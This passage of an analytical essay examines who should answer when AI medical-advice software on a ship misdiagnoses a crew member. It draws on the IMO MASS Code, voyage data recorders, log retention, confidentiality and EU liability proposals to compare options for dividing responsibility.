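The Uber crash in Arizona partly fits the pattern of unfairly blaming the operator when an automated system fails. Prosecutors did not charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But she had been watching a show instead of the road. Blaming the operator isn't always unfair, and a court has to ask what the particular operator could realistically have noticed and done.

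There are also good reasons to keep one person in command. During an emergency the crew must know whose order to follow, and a helicopter pilot needs one answer about whether the ship will turn. Unlike the medical software, the master can weigh the cook's illness against the weather and everyone else's safety. If the master, the company and the maker shared command, each could wait for another to act.

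Under IMO's MASS Code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, however much of the work is autonomous. Masters can hand over to one another during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment. The master can work from a control centre ashore if nobody is on board, but otherwise has to be on the ship. IFSMA's *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026), an article from the international federation of shipmasters' associations, emphasises that the master keeps overall responsibility even when not on the ship.

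The rule is harder to apply when software acts by itself. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, points out that the draft Code seems to contradict itself by defining autonomous functions as those that operate without human intervention while also requiring human oversight. The adopted Code contains both provisions. It also requires that the master have the means to intervene, which reduces the problem, but he could still be responsible for an action that was over before he learned of it.

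Command doesn't have to determine who pays or whom the authorities punish. The master can have the final say on whether to divert, while the maker compensates the cook's family for a defect and the company corrects its procedure. EU product law already treats the maker this way. But a prosecutor or licensing authority could still single out the officer, and product law would not protect him.

### What an investigator would need

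All of these claims depend on what the software showed the officer at eight o'clock. An investigator would need at least:

- the officer's original entries and measurements, with times, and a list of the questions the software didn't ask
- the exact version of the software, model, settings and reference documents
- the advice as it appeared on the screen, including warnings and anything the officer had to scroll down to see
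- what the crew did next, including when they read the advice, whom they told and whether they tried to call a doctor

Running the case again can't replace these records, because a language model may answer the same question differently the second time, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version the ship used. But if the supplier has kept the old model, a rerun is useful. If 40 of 100 reruns produce a diagnosis of indigestion, the error was not a rare event. If changing "burning" to "tight" in the description of the symptoms changes the diagnosis, the investigator has found a weakness that probably affects other ships.

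Ships already keep several records, but none was designed for this:

| Record | What it could show about the cook | Minimum time kept |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage data recorder | The ship's position and course, and anything the officer told the master on the bridge | 48 hours in the protected copies, 30 days in the internal one |
| MASS Code log, if the Code applied | The software's automated decisions | 30 days |
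| AI Act log, if the system counted as high-risk | Events recorded automatically while the software was running | Six months |

A voyage data recorder, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, stores radar images, main alarms and sound from the bridge, but not what appeared on a computer in the ship's hospital. The logbook is not much more help, since SOLAS requires enough detail to reconstruct the voyage but not a medical consultation.

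The bridge watch alarm, which checks that the officer on watch is awake and responding, is a precedent for connecting new equipment to the recorder. According to *MGN 610*, British guidance on navigation safety, recorders installed from 2 December 2009 have to capture each stage of this alarm. Advice software could likewise send the recorder a short message with the time, the software version and the recommendation. After an engine-room emergency, investigators could then compare the advice with the alarms second by second.

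The MASS Code goes further than the rules for ordinary ships. Under section 9.10, the logs should allow investigators to restore a complete record of operations, including automated decisions, and should survive an incident. The flag administration and accident investigators should get the data on request. IMO also extends the requirement for a voyage data recorder to every ship the Code covers.

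But 30 days is a short time to keep the log in a medical case. The ship may need a week to reach port, and the post-mortem report may take several more. In the European Union, the family has three years to bring a product claim, starting when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is responsible, so the log could disappear long before the claim begins. Storage is no obstacle, because 1,000 consultations at 20 megabytes each, including photographs, take up 20 gigabytes. A company should freeze and copy the records after any death, evacuation or serious disagreement with the software, and keep them at least until the time for claims has passed.

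It is also unclear who would ask for them. IMO's casualty investigation code covers deaths directly connected with the operation of a ship, and an authority may decide that a heart attack is a natural death and so falls outside it. The Maritime Labour Convention requires every seafarer's death to be investigated, but investigators in a brief inquiry could easily stop at the medical cause without asking about the software.

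Medical confidentiality makes a full log harder to keep and share. The Maritime Labour Convention requires that a ship's completed medical report form be kept confidential and used only to help treat seafarers. Crew members may hide symptoms if they think their employer will read about them, which gives both the software and the doctor misleading information.

One solution is to divide the log. The technical part would hold the time, software version, urgency rating and crew response, under a case number instead of a name. The maker and the company could use it to look for patterns. The medical part would be encrypted and hold the symptoms, photographs and conversation. Only the treating doctor and an authorised investigator could open it. A crew of 20 would still know who was ill that day, so the technical part wouldn't be anonymous on board. The company should also limit who can see it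 ashore.

### Ways to divide responsibility

Legislators and companies have several ways to divide responsibility, and some can be combined.

| Who answers | What would change in the cook's case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The crew, for relying on the advice | The family has to prove that the officer or master was careless | The maker has little reason to improve the questionnaire |
| The company, for the software as for a crew member | The family can treat the software's mistake as the company's own | Nobody has agreed what counts as carelessness by software |
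| The company, regardless of fault | The family only has to prove that the software caused the death | Companies may avoid software that would have helped |
| The maker, for defects | The officer's mistake doesn't reduce the compensation | The family still has to establish a defect |
| An industry fund, regardless of fault | The family gets paid without a lawsuit | Nobody may find out what went wrong |

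The European Parliament proposed a version of the third option in 2020. It would have made operators of high-risk AI liable regardless of fault, up to €2 million for death or injury, and required them to carry insurance. If such software caused one death a year in a fleet of 1,000 ships, the cost would be at most €2,000 per ship a year, before the insurer's expenses. The Commission did not adopt that plan. In 2022 it proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

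The fund would be easiest on the family, because even if the maker were strictly liable, they could face years of argument about what counts as a defective diagnosis. It should pay only if the company and the maker hand over the logs, and it should charge more to those whose software keeps causing claims. Otherwise the fund would compensate the cook's family, but every other ship would keep using the same questionnaire.

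A company can also divide the tasks by contract before the ship sails. The maker could promise to send every case of chest pain to a doctor automatically and to keep each model version for ten years, the longest a product claim normally stays open. The company could promise to train the officers and pay for any diversion, and the TMAS could agree on which readings it needs. Such a contract can't limit the family's rights against the maker under EU product law, but it would settle much of the argument about who pays whom. In the cook's case, the automatic message would have reached a doctor shortly after eight, with almost four hours left to send a helicopter.
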